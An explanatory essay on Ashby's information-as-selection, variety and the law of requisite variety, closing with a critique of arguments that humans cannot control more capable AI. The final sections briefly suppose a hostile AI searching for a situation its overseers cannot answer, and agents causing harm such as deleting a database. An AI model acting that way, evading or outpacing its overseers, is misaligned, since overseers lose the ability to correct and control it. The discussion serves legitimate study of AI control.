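# Ashby's definition of information as selection among possibilities, and its use in arguments about controlling AI

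## Information as selection from a set of possibilities

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated information as a property of a set of possible messages. On this view, a single message carries no definite amount of information until someone specifies which other messages could have come instead. He measured information by counting the members of the set that a receiver can tell apart, and he called this count variety. From this he derived the law of requisite variety, which limits how far a regulator can reduce the effects of disturbances. Some writers on artificial intelligence now cite the law when arguing about whether people can control systems more capable than themselves. Their arguments are sound only if the counts they rely on are correct.

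Ashby adopts the mathematician Norbert Wiener's definition of cybernetics as "the science of control and communication, in the animal and the machine". Ashby, who was director of research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, wrote for physiologists, psychologists and sociologists who had avoided the subject because they thought it needed electronics and advanced mathematics. Readers need only elementary algebra to follow him. Throughout, he lists everything a machine could do before he explains what it does. For example, a physiologist who sees an ovum grow into a rabbit may ask where the energy comes from. Ashby takes the energy for granted and asks why the ovum became a rabbit when it could conceivably have become a dog, a fish or a teratoma (a disordered growth).

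The idea predates Ashby's book. In 1928 the engineer Ralph Hartley described communication as a series of eliminations, in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley*. In the sentence "Apples are red", "apples" eliminates all other fruits and objects, and "red" eliminates the other colours. Twenty years later, Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* built the modern theory on the same idea. It treats the actual message as one selected from a set, and says the engineer must design for every possible selection because the sender's choice is not known in advance. If the set is finite and all choices are equally likely, the number of messages, or its logarithm, measures the information that one choice produces. Ashby applied this simplest case from telephone engineering to machines, animals and brains.

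### The warder and the two wives

Ashby gives the example of a prisoner whose wife comes to visit. She is not allowed to send him any message, but the couple may have agreed on a code before his capture, and the warder knows that she wants to tell him whether the police have caught a confederate. She asks to send in a cup of coffee. The warder considers how one cup of coffee could differ from another. The signal might be whether the coffee has sugar, so he puts in plenty and tells the prisoner that he has done so. It might be whether there is a spoon, so he removes any spoon and says that regulations forbid them. It might be tea instead of coffee, but the canteen has only coffee at that hour, and the couple know it.

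At each step the warder cuts the possibilities down to one, so the cup can no longer transmit anything. He doesn't need to break the code or even know whether one exists. But he must tell the prisoner what he has done, because a prisoner who still believed his wife had chosen the sugar would read something into it. His list of possibilities must also be complete. Later in the same chapter, Ashby lets a cup of coffee carry one of three messages by arriving hot, tepid or cold, which this warder has not thought of.

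The second example concerns two soldiers, held prisoner by different countries, whose wives each receive the message "I am well". Country A lets prisoners choose among "I am well", "I am slightly ill" and "I am seriously ill". Country B permits only "I am well", which there means no more than "I am alive". Because the wives know these rules, they learn different things from the same words. Ashby gives no figures, but the information can be measured in bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible messages. This gives about 1.58 bits for country A, with three possible messages, and 0 bits for country B, with one.

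Ashby adds in a parenthesis that "no message" is also in the set. Counting it gives country A four possibilities, or 2 bits, and country B two possibilities, or 1 bit. The second wife's card, which carried no information on the first count, now lets her learn that her husband is alive. Which count is right depends on what the two countries do. If country B sent a card for every prisoner, living or dead, "no message" would never occur and the card would again carry 0 bits.

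### Variety, in counts and in bits

Variety is the number of distinguishable elements in a set. A row of twelve letters made up only of a's, b's and c's has a variety of three. Ashby also uses the word for the base-2 logarithm of that number, and the context shows which he means. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 52, or 5.7 bits. A set whose members are all alike has a variety of one, or 0 bits, which is the condition the warder was trying to reach.

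The logarithm turns multiplication into addition. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart but can't tell males from females. His wife can tell the sexes apart but not the breeds. He can distinguish 3 bits and she can distinguish 1, so together they can distinguish 4 bits, or sixteen classes. Likewise, twenty independent yes-or-no answers give 20 bits, enough to distinguish 1,048,576 objects.

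Ashby concludes that variety is not intrinsic to a set, and that a well-defined count may require specifying the observer and what that observer can discriminate. For example, a semaphore has two arms, each of which can take any of eight positions, so a signaller has 64 combinations, or 6 bits. A distant observer who cannot tell which arm is which sees "arm A up, arm B down" and its reverse as the same signal. Although the semaphore and the signaller's use of it are unchanged, this observer can distinguish only 36 combinations, or about 5.2 bits. In 8 of these the arms are in the same position, and in the other 28 they are in different positions.

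Later summaries tend to blur the distinction between the states a system can take and the states an observer can tell apart. In *Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of cybernetics, Joslyn and Heylighen (1992) define variety as the logarithm of the number of states a system can be in. They describe it both as the system's freedom to take up a state and as our uncertainty about which state it is in. These quantities differ in the semaphore example, because the signaller can choose among 64 positions but a distant observer can distinguish only 36.

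### Constraint

Constraint is a relation between two sets. It exists when the variety under one condition is less than the variety under another. The human sexes have a variety of 1 bit, and a school that admits only boys has 0 bits, so the school shows constraint. Ashby's main illustration is the British traffic light, whose three lamps run through red, red with yellow, green, and yellow. Each lamp is sometimes on and sometimes off, so the three could show eight combinations, or 3 bits, if they were independent. Only four combinations appear, which is 2 bits, the same variety as two independent lamps.

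A constraint can be slight or severe. If an officer orders that no man in a squad may stand next to another with the same birthday, the order excludes few arrangements. If the officer instead forbids any man to stand on the left of a taller one, only one arrangement is possible, unless two of the men are the same height.

Scientific laws also narrow a set of possibilities. Of all the combinations of planetary positions and velocities one could write down, Newton's law rules out most. Prediction depends on such exclusions. Ashby remarks that if an aircraft could jump from any point to any other from one second to the next, the best anti-aircraft predictor would be useless. Real aircraft cannot jump, and each design and each pilot has a characteristic way of flying. A predictor is useful to the extent that these constraints narrow down where the aircraft can be.

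Ashby makes the same case for learning, using one of Pavlov's experiments. Heat, touch and food could each be present or absent, which makes eight possible combinations, but Pavlov presented only four. In those four, the animal received food whenever it was touched and never otherwise, with or without heat, and it could learn this regularity. Had all eight combinations occurred, there would have been nothing particular to learn. The same is true of a person learning to answer A with 2, B with 5 and C with 3. The training sequence contains three of the nine possible pairs, and if it contained all nine, no association could form.

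The argument shows that learning requires constraint, but not how much of the constraint a given learner will find. The maze may have a pattern that no rat ever picks up. Ashby says that where a constraint exists, somebody can usually take advantage of it, and he reads much of Shannon's work as a demonstration of this. For example, Shannon points out that a telegraph code saves time by giving E the shortest signal, a single dot, because English uses some letters far more than others.

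### How a machine loses variety

Suppose a machine follows a fixed rule that sends each state to exactly one next state. In Ashby's example the rule sends A to B, B to C, and C to C. Start a number of identical machines in all three states and apply the rule to each of them twice:

| | At the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines started at A | A | B | C |
| Machines started at B | B | C | C |
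| Machines started at C | C | C | C |
| Variety | 3 (1.58 bits) | 2 (1 bit) | 1 (0 bits) |

Two states can go to the same successor, but one state can never split into two, so variety under such a rule stays level or falls. It stays level only when the rule is one-to-one over the states that occur, which Ashby calls a very special case. An exercise gives an idea of how special. If each state goes to a successor picked at random, and there are many states, the first step alone cuts the variety to about two-thirds. (He compares this to *n* hunters who each shoot one deer at random from a herd of *n*: some deer take several bullets and others escape.)

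When a coding machine turns two different messages into the same output, no decoder can tell which one went in. One of Ashby's small coding machines accepts nine different two-letter messages but emits only eight different outputs, because two of the messages come out as BC. A receiver who gets BC is worse off than a signaller who has lost the code-book, because someone else could still decode the signaller's message.

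The hot, tepid or cold cup of coffee works the same way. As it stands, a hot cup becomes tepid and a tepid cup becomes cold. Eventually every cup is cold, so its temperature no longer shows what the sender chose. But an observer who knows this rule becomes more certain of the cup's present temperature over time, even without seeing it. Similarly, after two steps in the table, someone who has never looked at the machines knows that they are all at C, but it is no longer possible to tell where any of them began by looking at them.

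### Entropy, and when it applies

Counting treats a rare possibility and a common one alike. Shannon's entropy weights each by its probability. For probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ).

Ashby returns to the traffic light and gives its four combinations durations of 25, 5, 25 and 5 seconds. A motorist who arrives at irregular times will find red about 42 per cent of the time, red with yellow 8 per cent, green 42 per cent and yellow 8 per cent. The entropy is 1.63 bits. (He worked from the rounded percentages; the exact fractions give 1.65.) Counting the four combinations gives a logarithmic variety of 2 bits, and the entropy would also be 2 bits if each combination lasted 15 seconds. For a fixed number of possibilities, entropy is greatest when they are equally probable, and that maximum equals the logarithmic variety.

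Ashby notes that Wiener and Shannon attach opposite signs to the same sum, but that this makes no difference because both measure the drop in uncertainty when a message arrives. Shannon considers the case in which the message leaves the receiver certain, so the information gained equals the initial uncertainty. The first soldier's wife has four possibilities before the message arrives and one afterwards, so she gains 2 bits if the four were equally likely.

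He then lists what Shannon's measure assumes. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the list of possibilities must be complete. For a source that emits one state after another, the chance of each next state must depend only on the present state, or the analyst must redefine the states until it does. The source must also have run long enough to settle into steady proportions, because its entropy is an average weighted by those proportions. His example is a pond insect that moves at random between bank, water and pebbles. The entropy of its next move is 0.811 bits when it is on the bank or in the water and 1.061 bits when it is under the pebbles. In the long run it spends 45, 43 and 12 per cent of its time in these places, so the average is 0.842 bits per move, though that figure would not yet apply to an insect just placed under the pebbles.

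Ashby thinks telephone engineering commonly meets these conditions and biology does so much less often. He wants a detailed check before anyone applies the theorems to living things, and he is equally wary of loose talk linking Shannon's entropy to the entropy of physics. He compares the area to "a jungle full of pitfalls", where a slight change of assumptions can turn a rigorous truth into nonsense.

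A further restriction is that Ashby treats probabilities as observed frequencies. If 82 of the 100 men in a village are married, the probability 0.82 describes the village and cannot be found by examining one man. He advises against assigning a probability to life on Mars, because there can be no frequency for it. Statisticians who treat probability as a degree of belief would reject this restriction, and the entropy formula works equally well with their numbers. The entropy then describes a person's uncertainty, so two people can calculate different values. Under Ashby's stricter rule, one can still count the possibilities in a case that has never happened before, but cannot calculate its entropy.

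### What the count leaves out

Ashby sets aside any meaning a message may have, as Shannon had done. Weaver writes in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can therefore be exactly equivalent as information. He adds that the engineering side of communication may still have a bearing on meaning, although it does not depend on meaning itself.

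Variety also doesn't depend on whether the chosen message is true. If the prisoner in country A is seriously ill but picks "I am well" to spare his wife, the variety of the set doesn't change. Nor does variety depend on how important the message is. Whether the police have caught the confederate is 1 bit, and so is the result of a coin toss. One exercise describes an animal that performs an elaborate courtship ritual or doesn't, depending on whether a hormone is at a high or a low level. However intricate the hormone and the ritual are, only two messages can pass, so the variety is 1 bit.

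The definition also rules out the common way of talking about information as a substance inside an object, which Ashby thinks creates needless difficulties. An envelope can contain a message, he writes, but not variety, because the message is a single thing; only a set of envelopes can show variety. The same holds for a machine, which is in only one state at any moment.

A machine's variety, then, depends on where the set of states comes from, and Ashby offers several sources. The set may consist of many copies of one design, such as the Model T Ford, each in its own state. It may be one machine on many occasions. Or a theorist who does not know which state the machine is in may list all the states it could be in. These sources can give very different varieties for the same machine. If a machine came to rest long ago, its variety over its recent history is one, while a theorist who knows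 nothing of that history may list a thousand possible states.

Even for the traffic light, the amount of information has several correct values, depending on the set of possibilities and what the observer knows about it. If the three lamps could each be on or off independently, the amount would be 3 bits. Counting only the four combinations that occur gives 2 bits. For a motorist who arrives at a random time, the entropy is 1.65 bits. A motorist who has just seen red and yellow come on together knows that green follows, so the next change provides 0 bits.

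## From channel limits to the law of requisite variety

Ashby calls anything a channel if its input can put it into one of several states and it passes that state on to a receiver. A telegraph key, with two states, and a newspaper, with a great many, are both channels. If a source can reach a receiver only through a channel with *r* states, the receiver's variety can grow by at most log₂ *r* bits at each step, and by at most ten times that over ten steps. Ashby draws the corollary that "given long enough, any transducer can transmit any amount of variety", where a transducer is a machine with an input.

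One of Ashby's exercises is to find the one light coin among 27 using a balance. A weighing has three possible results, so it gives at most 1.58 bits, while picking out one coin from 27 takes 4.75 bits. No method can therefore guarantee success in fewer than three weighings. Three are enough if the first compares nine coins with nine, the second compares three with three from the group that holds the light coin, and the third compares one with one from the three that include it.

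A slow channel can eventually carry the 4.75 bits because the amount is fixed. If the source keeps producing variety, the channel has to keep up with it. The pond insect of the previous section, moving once every 20 seconds, produces about 2.53 bits a minute. An observer in the hills who can send or withhold one puff of smoke every 15 seconds has a capacity of 4 bits a minute, so by Shannon's theorem some code will let the smoke report all of the insect's movements. If the observer could send or withhold a puff only every 30 seconds, the capacity would be 2 bits a minute, and the report would fall steadily further behind.

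### Regulation as blocking variety

A regulator has to block variety, which a telephone engineer wants to transmit. Ashby imagines choosing between two water-baths after testing each for a day against similar disturbances. One bath's temperature record wanders, and the other's is nearly flat. He prefers the bath with the flat record because the record gives him no information about which draughts or cold objects disturbed it. Likewise, someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can't tell what the weather is like. A bath that stayed steady at the wrong temperature would be just as uninformative, so Ashby also requires the temperature to stay within the desired range.

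A tortoise's shell blocks variety passively. It reduces all kinds of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside, and the tortoise does not have to register which blow fell. A fencer without armour must watch for each thrust and respond with a suitable parry. If he succeeds, his blood volume stays normal, much as if he had not fought. A lot of information about the thrusts reaches his eyes and arm, and he uses it to keep their effects from his body. The law of requisite variety sets a minimum on how varied such responses must be.

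### The game and the law

Ashby sets regulation aside and describes a game between two players, D and R. D picks a row of a table. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. R wants the outcome *a*.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always get *a* here by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R can also force *b* or *c*, and so has complete control over the outcome. But if R mistakenly answered with γ, β and α, the outcome would be *c* every time, which is constant but not the intended *a*.

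To find a general limit, Ashby considers only tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. R then has to pay attention, because a fixed reply would let through as many outcomes as D has moves. Suppose such a table has *r* rows and *c* columns, and R has settled on one reply to each row. Any given outcome appears at most once in each column, so it can be the result in at most *c* rows. R has *r* rows to deal with, so at least *r*/*c* different outcomes must occur. In bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

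*V*(E) ≥ *V*(D) − *V*(R)

Here *V*(D), *V*(R) and *V*(E) are the logarithmic varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes. This is the law of requisite variety. If D's variety is fixed, the only way to lower the minimum variety of the outcomes is to give R more responses. Ashby admits that simple cases hardly need a law. A press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in exposure and distance obviously needs twenty camera settings to make the negatives uniform.

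### Two tables that the count does not settle

The law gives a minimum, and a particular table may not let R reach it. Ashby's main example has nine rows and three columns of outcomes. The column on the right adds one good set of choices for R:

| D's move | α | β | γ | Outcome R picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | k |
| 2 | k | e | f | k |
| 3 | m | k | a | k |
| 4 | b | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | q | c | c |
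| 6 | h | h | m | h |
| 7 | j | d | d | j |
| 8 | a | p | j | j |
| 9 | l | n | h | h |

None of Ashby's three columns contains a repeat, so at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes must occur. R can't reduce the number below five, because no two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share an outcome. The choices on the right achieve this minimum, producing only *k*, *b*, *c*, *h* and *j*.

Having enough responses is therefore necessary but not sufficient. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022), which extends the law to systems with many components, includes the same warning that a system may have a different response for every condition and still choose inappropriate ones. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, miss this when they write the law as an equation in which the minimum variety of outcomes equals *V*(D)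 − *V*(R), or zero if that is negative. For the nine-row table, their equation gives 1.58 bits, but the true minimum is 2.32. Ashby is partly to blame, since he also calls the difference "VO's minimum" (VO is his symbol for the variety of outcomes), after a proof that assumes the most favourable case for R.

Another of his tables errs in R's favour:

| D's move | α | β | γ | δ | Replies that give *a* |
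|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d | a | a | γ or δ |
| 2 | a | d | a | d | α or γ |
| 3 | d | a | a | a | β, γ or δ |
| 4 | d | b | a | b | γ only |
| 5 | d | a | b | d | β only |

D has five moves, yet R can always get *a* with two responses, γ against the first four moves and β against the fifth. If D never plays 5, R can play γ without knowing D's move. The simple form of the law, which would divide five by two and predict at least three outcomes, doesn't apply here because *a* appears four times in column γ. R's success also depends on the target. R cannot guarantee *b*, which is missing from rows 2 and 3, or *c*, which is missing from the whole table, however closely R watches D.

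Ashby corrects for the repeats. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, it can be the result in as many as *k* × *c* rows, and the law becomes

*V*(E) ≥ *V*(D) − log₂ *k* − *V*(R).

In the five-row table, *k* is 4. With a single reply, at least 5/4 outcomes must remain possible, which rounds up to two. Using only γ gives two outcomes, *a* and *b*. With two replies, the minimum falls to one.

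In one of the exercises, a butler benefits from the same kind of repetition. He expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Two would accept sherry and the third would accept gin, so the two drinks in the cellar are enough for all three possible guests. A tortoise's shell is the extreme case, where one unchanging response protects against nearly every blow. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page in an online encyclopaedia of cybernetics, subtracts a similar term for what it calls buffering.

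### Entropy and the information a controller gathers

Ashby also proves the law for disturbances that keep coming with steady probabilities. Write *H*(R|D) for the uncertainty that remains about R's response once D is known. The joint uncertainty about D and R is the same whichever comes first:

*H*(D) + *H*(R|D) = *H*(R) + *H*(D|R).

The rule against repeats becomes *H*(E|R) ≥ *H*(D|R), meaning that when R's response is fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Putting *H*(E|R) in place of *H*(D|R) gives

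*H*(D) + *H*(R|D) ≤ *H*(R) + *H*(E|R).

The right-hand side is the joint uncertainty about R and E, which can't be more than *H*(R) + *H*(E). Therefore

*H*(E) ≥ *H*(D) + *H*(R|D) − *H*(R).

The minimum is lowest when D's move fully determines R's response, because *H*(R|D) is then zero. This leaves *H*(D) − *H*(R), as in the version with counts. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) identifies *H*(R) − *H*(R|D) as the mutual information between regulator and disturbance, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. So, without repeats, regulation can lower the entropy of the outcome by at most this amount. For example, if R plays the three-by-three game by rolling a die and D's moves are equally likely, R's responses have 1.58 bits of entropy but carry no information about D, so the outcomes keep their full 1.58 bits.

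Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a similar limit for physical systems. They start from uncertainty about the state X of the system itself and ask how far a controller C can reduce it. An open-loop controller acts without measuring anything, and a closed-loop controller measures first. Their theorem is

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(X;C).

Δ*H*(closed) is the reduction in entropy with measurement. Δ*H*(open) is the largest reduction any action could achieve without measurement, whatever the starting probabilities. *I*(X;C) is the information the controller gathers.

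The proof is easiest to follow in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Once a closed-loop controller has taken its reading, it acts like an open-loop controller on whichever states are still possible. The reading has removed *I*(X;C) bits of uncertainty on average, and the action can remove at most Δ*H*(open) more. An onlooker who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the system's state as the controller is.

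Their example is a controller that can either leave a bit alone or flip it. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, neither action helps unless the controller looks first. With 1 bit of information, it can make the bit 0 every time. But if it had an action that set the bit to 0 regardless, it wouldn't need the information. Ashby's entropy formula has the same form once he allows for repeated outcomes. The total reduction in entropy is at most what a fixed response can achieve plus the information R has about D. Touchette and Lloyd add that control requires more than limiting entropy, as shown by the muddled player who always gets *c*.

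*Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes related limits on how well feedback can suppress disturbances. These hold for any stabilising controller that doesn't use future information, including one that learns, so a better learning method might come closer to such a limit but couldn't pass it.

### The regulator as a channel

Ashby also states the law in terms of channels, so that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. This version corresponds to Shannon's Theorem 10, under which the amount of noise a correction channel can remove from a message is limited by the amount of information the channel can carry. In regulation, disturbance takes the place of noise, and constancy is the message to preserve. Ashby recalls in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) that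 he found his law first and noticed the connection to Shannon's theorem afterwards.

In one exercise, a general faces ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter, so he receives 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's variety is ten million. Even with perfect information about the enemy, he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. He therefore can't achieve complete regulation if every manoeuvre needs a different response. If one order works against many manoeuvres, he needs much less capacity, but these figures don't show how often that happens.

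R may also receive information about a disturbance too late. A thermostat can't detect that someone is about to put a cold flask into the bath, so it responds only when the water starts to cool. If it held the temperature perfectly constant, it would lose the information it needs to regulate it. Ashby concludes that a regulator that relies on errors for its information can't be perfect. It can still be very useful when a small error does little harm and leaves time to prevent a large one.

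### What the law needs from the facts

Ashby writes that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It concerns how outcomes can be arranged in a rectangular table, so no new circuit or newly discovered element could overthrow it. He compares it to the "theorem" that four objects can form a square and three cannot. Anyone applying the law to a ship or a hospital still needs experiments to fill in the table, because they have to find out which disturbances occur, what follows from each response, and how often different disturbances can share a response. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) treats how disturbances are counted as the key assumption in any real application.

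In another exercise, Ashby uses successful regulation to estimate the variety of the disturbances. A ship's telegraph can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds, and its wheel can take one of fifty positions every second, for a total of about 6.3 bits a second. Since experience shows that this is normally enough, Ashby asks the reader to estimate an upper limit for the disturbances from gusts, traffic and shoals. The estimate covers only differences that call for different steering, because a helmsman can ignore most of the sea's variety.

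Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to miss options. The warning is fair, since a designer who insisted on five responses for the five-row table would waste at least three. But a theorem that is true by logic can still be useful, and this one rules out any design that needs three camera settings to do the work of twenty. The notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* describes the law as a very simple theorem with profound consequences, which is compatible with much of what Dewhurst objects to.

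Many citations of the law omit its conditions. *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, the introduction to a reprint of a 1968 paper by Ashby, says that references to the law often distort what he wrote or have only a tenuous connection to it. *Complexity Control* (2024), for instance, states as a rule that a governing system must be about as complex as the larger system it governs. Ashby's theorem compares the number of disturbances with the number of responses, for a given table of outcomes, and neither number measures how complex a system is.

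### Very large systems and amplified regulation

Ashby argues that large systems tend to be hard to regulate because each part may start in an unknown state and let in its own disturbances, not because of size in itself. A regulator with fixed capacity can do only so much, so an ecologist or economist has to choose which disturbances to deal with. Ashby applies the same limit to dictators, writing that Hitler's control over Germany, in the sense of regulation, "amounted to just 1 man-power". He leaves this claim to be tested in the future. It can be true only if Hitler alone counts as the regulator, because officials who gathered information and acted for him had capacities of their own.

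A regulator without enough capacity can accept a lower standard or acquire more capacity. If it can do neither, its only remaining option is to find a constraint, which would mean that the disturbances have less variety than they seemed to. The constraint Ashby examines most closely is repetition. Suppose that a draught, sunshine or a cold object may affect a water-bath at any moment. A run of 400 such disturbances has 3⁴⁰⁰ possible forms, or about 634 bits. But a machine that gives the right response to each of the three disturbances can handle every such run. There are 27 ways to assign three responses to three disturbances, so selecting that machine takes only 4.75 bits.

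Whoever needs the regulation can therefore either do the work or build a machine to do it. Ashby treats design as selection, the reduction of many possible machines to one, and measures it in bits. Selection can be quick even among an enormous number of possibilities. He imagines looking for one atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Testing a million a second would take far too long, but someone who could ask each second which half of the remainder contained the atom would finish in just over four minutes. The method works only if the searcher can sort the possibilities into groups. A machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values, has about 10⁷⁰ settings. If each input affects a separate part that the designer can test by itself, 1,250 trials will cover them all. If every input affects every part, the designer cannot use this shortcut.

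Building the regulator can also amplify the builder's capacity. A bath that needs its temperature raised or lowered 100 times a day requires 36,500 one-bit corrections a year. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat performs about 36 times that much selection in a year. Similarly, twenty men can't keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity by working the controls themselves, but they may manage it as mechanics maintaining air-conditioners.

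Under the law, regulation requires enough capacity, but not all of that capacity has to come from the mechanics. Each air conditioner gets information about temperature and humidity directly from its own room, not through a mechanic. The people who design and manufacture the machines also contribute. Similarly, genes build a brain that learns from its surroundings and becomes a better regulator than the genes could have specified. Ashby asks whether people might likewise form a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

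The mechanics still have to regulate, but the disturbances they face are now breakdowns and wrong settings instead of changes in the weather. They need enough capacity to notice and correct these faults.

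## The argument that human overseers cannot match a more capable AI

Some writers on AI put people in the place of Ashby's regulator and an AI system in the place of the disturbance. The overseer is whichever person, team or institution has to keep the AI's effects acceptable. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. If every situation needs its own response, an overseer with fewer responses than there are situations can't keep every outcome acceptable.
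2. A more capable AI produces more kinds of situation.
3. Each kind of situation needs its own response.
4. People have a limited number of responses and can choose only so many in an hour.
5. So, once AI is capable enough, some outcomes escape human control.

Only premise 1 comes from Ashby. Premise 2 is a claim about AI, and it has to mean that the number of situations keeps growing until it exceeds what people can handle. Premise 3 states as a fact about AI what Ashby's theorem only assumes, that no response gives the same result twice. Premise 4 is a claim about people that is undisputed in some form. A reader can therefore accept everything Ashby proved and still reject the conclusion.

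### The versions in circulation

Stephen Fowler published the most explicit version, *Requisite Variety*, on the forum LessWrong on 21 April 2023. It begins with a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with four rooms. The remote control has one button, which sends the robot to the living room. Its replacement has two buttons and the next has three, and the buyer knows without trying the third remote that it must be returned, because three buttons can't select among four rooms. Fowler concedes in a footnote that a series of presses could signal more rooms, though still a finite number if messages have a maximum length. Two buttons would be enough for four rooms if each message were two presses. One button would also be enough if it made the robot clean the whole flat and the owner didn't mind when it cleaned each room.

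Fowler's formal definition allows for that last case. It sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. A set of responses controls a set of disturbances if every disturbance can be met with at least one response in the set that gives an acceptable outcome. The requisite variety of the disturbances is the size of the smallest such set, so one response may serve many disturbances. In Ashby's five-row table, the requisite variety is 2 if only *a* is acceptable. If *b* is acceptable too, it drops to 1, because γ then works against every disturbance. Requisite variety equals the number of disturbances only when no response works against two of them, which is what premise 3 claims.

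Fowler then imagines a team of people answering questions from an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work. The AGI is completely truthful, is perfect at spotting potential problems, and asks the team whenever it is unsure. Fowler, who labels this part speculative, lists four ways things could go:

- The questions outrun human thought, and people lose control.
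- People enhance their own minds and keep up.
- The number of important decisions per hour stays level although the system grows. Fowler thinks this would be extremely lucky.
- A finite amount of information about what people want turns out to be enough. It might be small, or it might be as large as a description of a human brain, in which case the AGI might end up simulating brains to consult.

The post's summary is more definite than this list. It says people must either dramatically improve their cognitive "throughput" or ultimately surrender control, but they do neither in the third scenario or in the better half of the fourth.

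Daniel Murfet's *The Queen's Dilemma*, also on LessWrong, describes a chess team of a person and an AI. The person may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. An AI partner told to win above all else might box the queen in, so that the person's weaker moves do less damage. Murfet adds in one sentence that Ashby's law "suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems". A commenter, guessing that the human was the regulator and the AI the disturber, asked how the law suggests such limits and how Murfet saw capability in terms of variety.

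Murfet replied that he had Ashby's channel version of the law in mind. In his account, advanced AIs fill the environment and supply the disturbances, and people need a correction channel with enough capacity to keep their effects from reaching what he calls our "cognitive genetic material". Ashby had written that a species survives by blocking disturbances on their way to its gene-pattern. Murfet gives no capacity for the channel and no rate for the disturbances, so the question about capability remains open.

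Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, cites Ashby in a survey of thirteen fields, most of which have results he reads as evidence that people can't fully control advanced AI. The passage on Ashby is mostly quotations, with two sentences of Yampolskiy's own argument. He writes that people can't model a superintelligent system, and that Ashby showed control requires a model. He also argues that a superintelligence must be able to create new knowledge to have the variety that safety requires, and that limiting what it creates would remove that variety. He doesn't count disturbances or responses, or derive anything from Ashby's law.

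His first sentence relies on a different theorem, Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that people still debate whether their paper shows this. The wording Yampolskiy quotes covers only regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple", and an overseer may not need to be maximally successful or maximally simple. His second sentence confuses needing many responses with needing all of them. In the five-row table, a rule against α and δ does not weaken the regulator, since β and γ are enough. A ban on dangerous outputs might or might not remove a response an AI needs, and one could tell only from the table of outcomes.

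In that second sentence, Yampolskiy also reverses the roles in the law, making the AI the regulator and the world the source of disturbances. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies the law to AI agents in the same way, stating that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise every disturbance, though it omits the condition about repeated outcomes. Aliman and Kester apply requisite variety to an AI's ethical utility function, the formula by which it ranks outcomes. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, they conclude that this function must be a model of human ethical intuitions to avoid violating those of most people. An AI may well need many responses to cope with the world, but that number doesn't determine how many problems it causes for the people overseeing it.

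### Which situations count

Ashby linked capability to variety in a 1958 passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He observed that every intelligence test requires selecting one of the few right answers from a larger set. He therefore treated intelligence as a power of appropriate selection, which can't exceed a person's capacity to take in information and pass it on. On this account, a more capable AI is a better regulator, but it doesn't necessarily create more disturbances for others. In chess, for example, a strong program has the same legal moves available as a weak one in the same position, and it beats people by choosing better among them. People who lose to it have enough moves available but fail to find the right ones.

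Arguments that an AI is unmanageable usually count its internal states or its possible outputs. Suppose a model writes replies of 100 words, drawing each word from a vocabulary of 10,000. If every sequence counts, it has 10,000¹⁰⁰ possible replies, or about 1,329 bits. An overseer who only has to decide whether a reply may go to a customer needs 1 bit. Most of the other differences between replies are in wording, which the overseer can ignore, as Ashby's helmsman ignores most of the sea. Two outputs count as different disturbances only if the overseer's acceptable responses to them differ.

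Premise 2 is still plausible for many systems. An AI that runs code and spends money can cause problems that one limited to drafting letters can't, such as deleting a database. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that agent systems acquire more kinds of authority as they grow, and that each new kind can bring failures that the old responses don't cover. Fowler's truthful AGI reports its problems, but a hostile AI could search for a disturbance its overseers can't answer. They would then have to prepare for the worst case, however rare it is in ordinary use.

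### Refusing and stopping

If stopping the AI always led to an acceptable outcome, the requisite variety would be 1, however many things could go wrong. The overseers could stop it at the outset without ever observing it, but they would get no work out of it. If they want the work, they need two responses, "continue" and "stop", and they have to know which one the situation calls for. Without that knowledge, as *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* notes, a regulator can only try actions blindly. So two responses may be enough for a million kinds of situation, provided that somebody or something can sort them into two groups.

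Telling safe plans from dangerous ones may be difficult, but that difficulty is different from the one in premise 3. Overseers who can't do it lack information about the disturbance, and they would still lack it if they had every response they could want.

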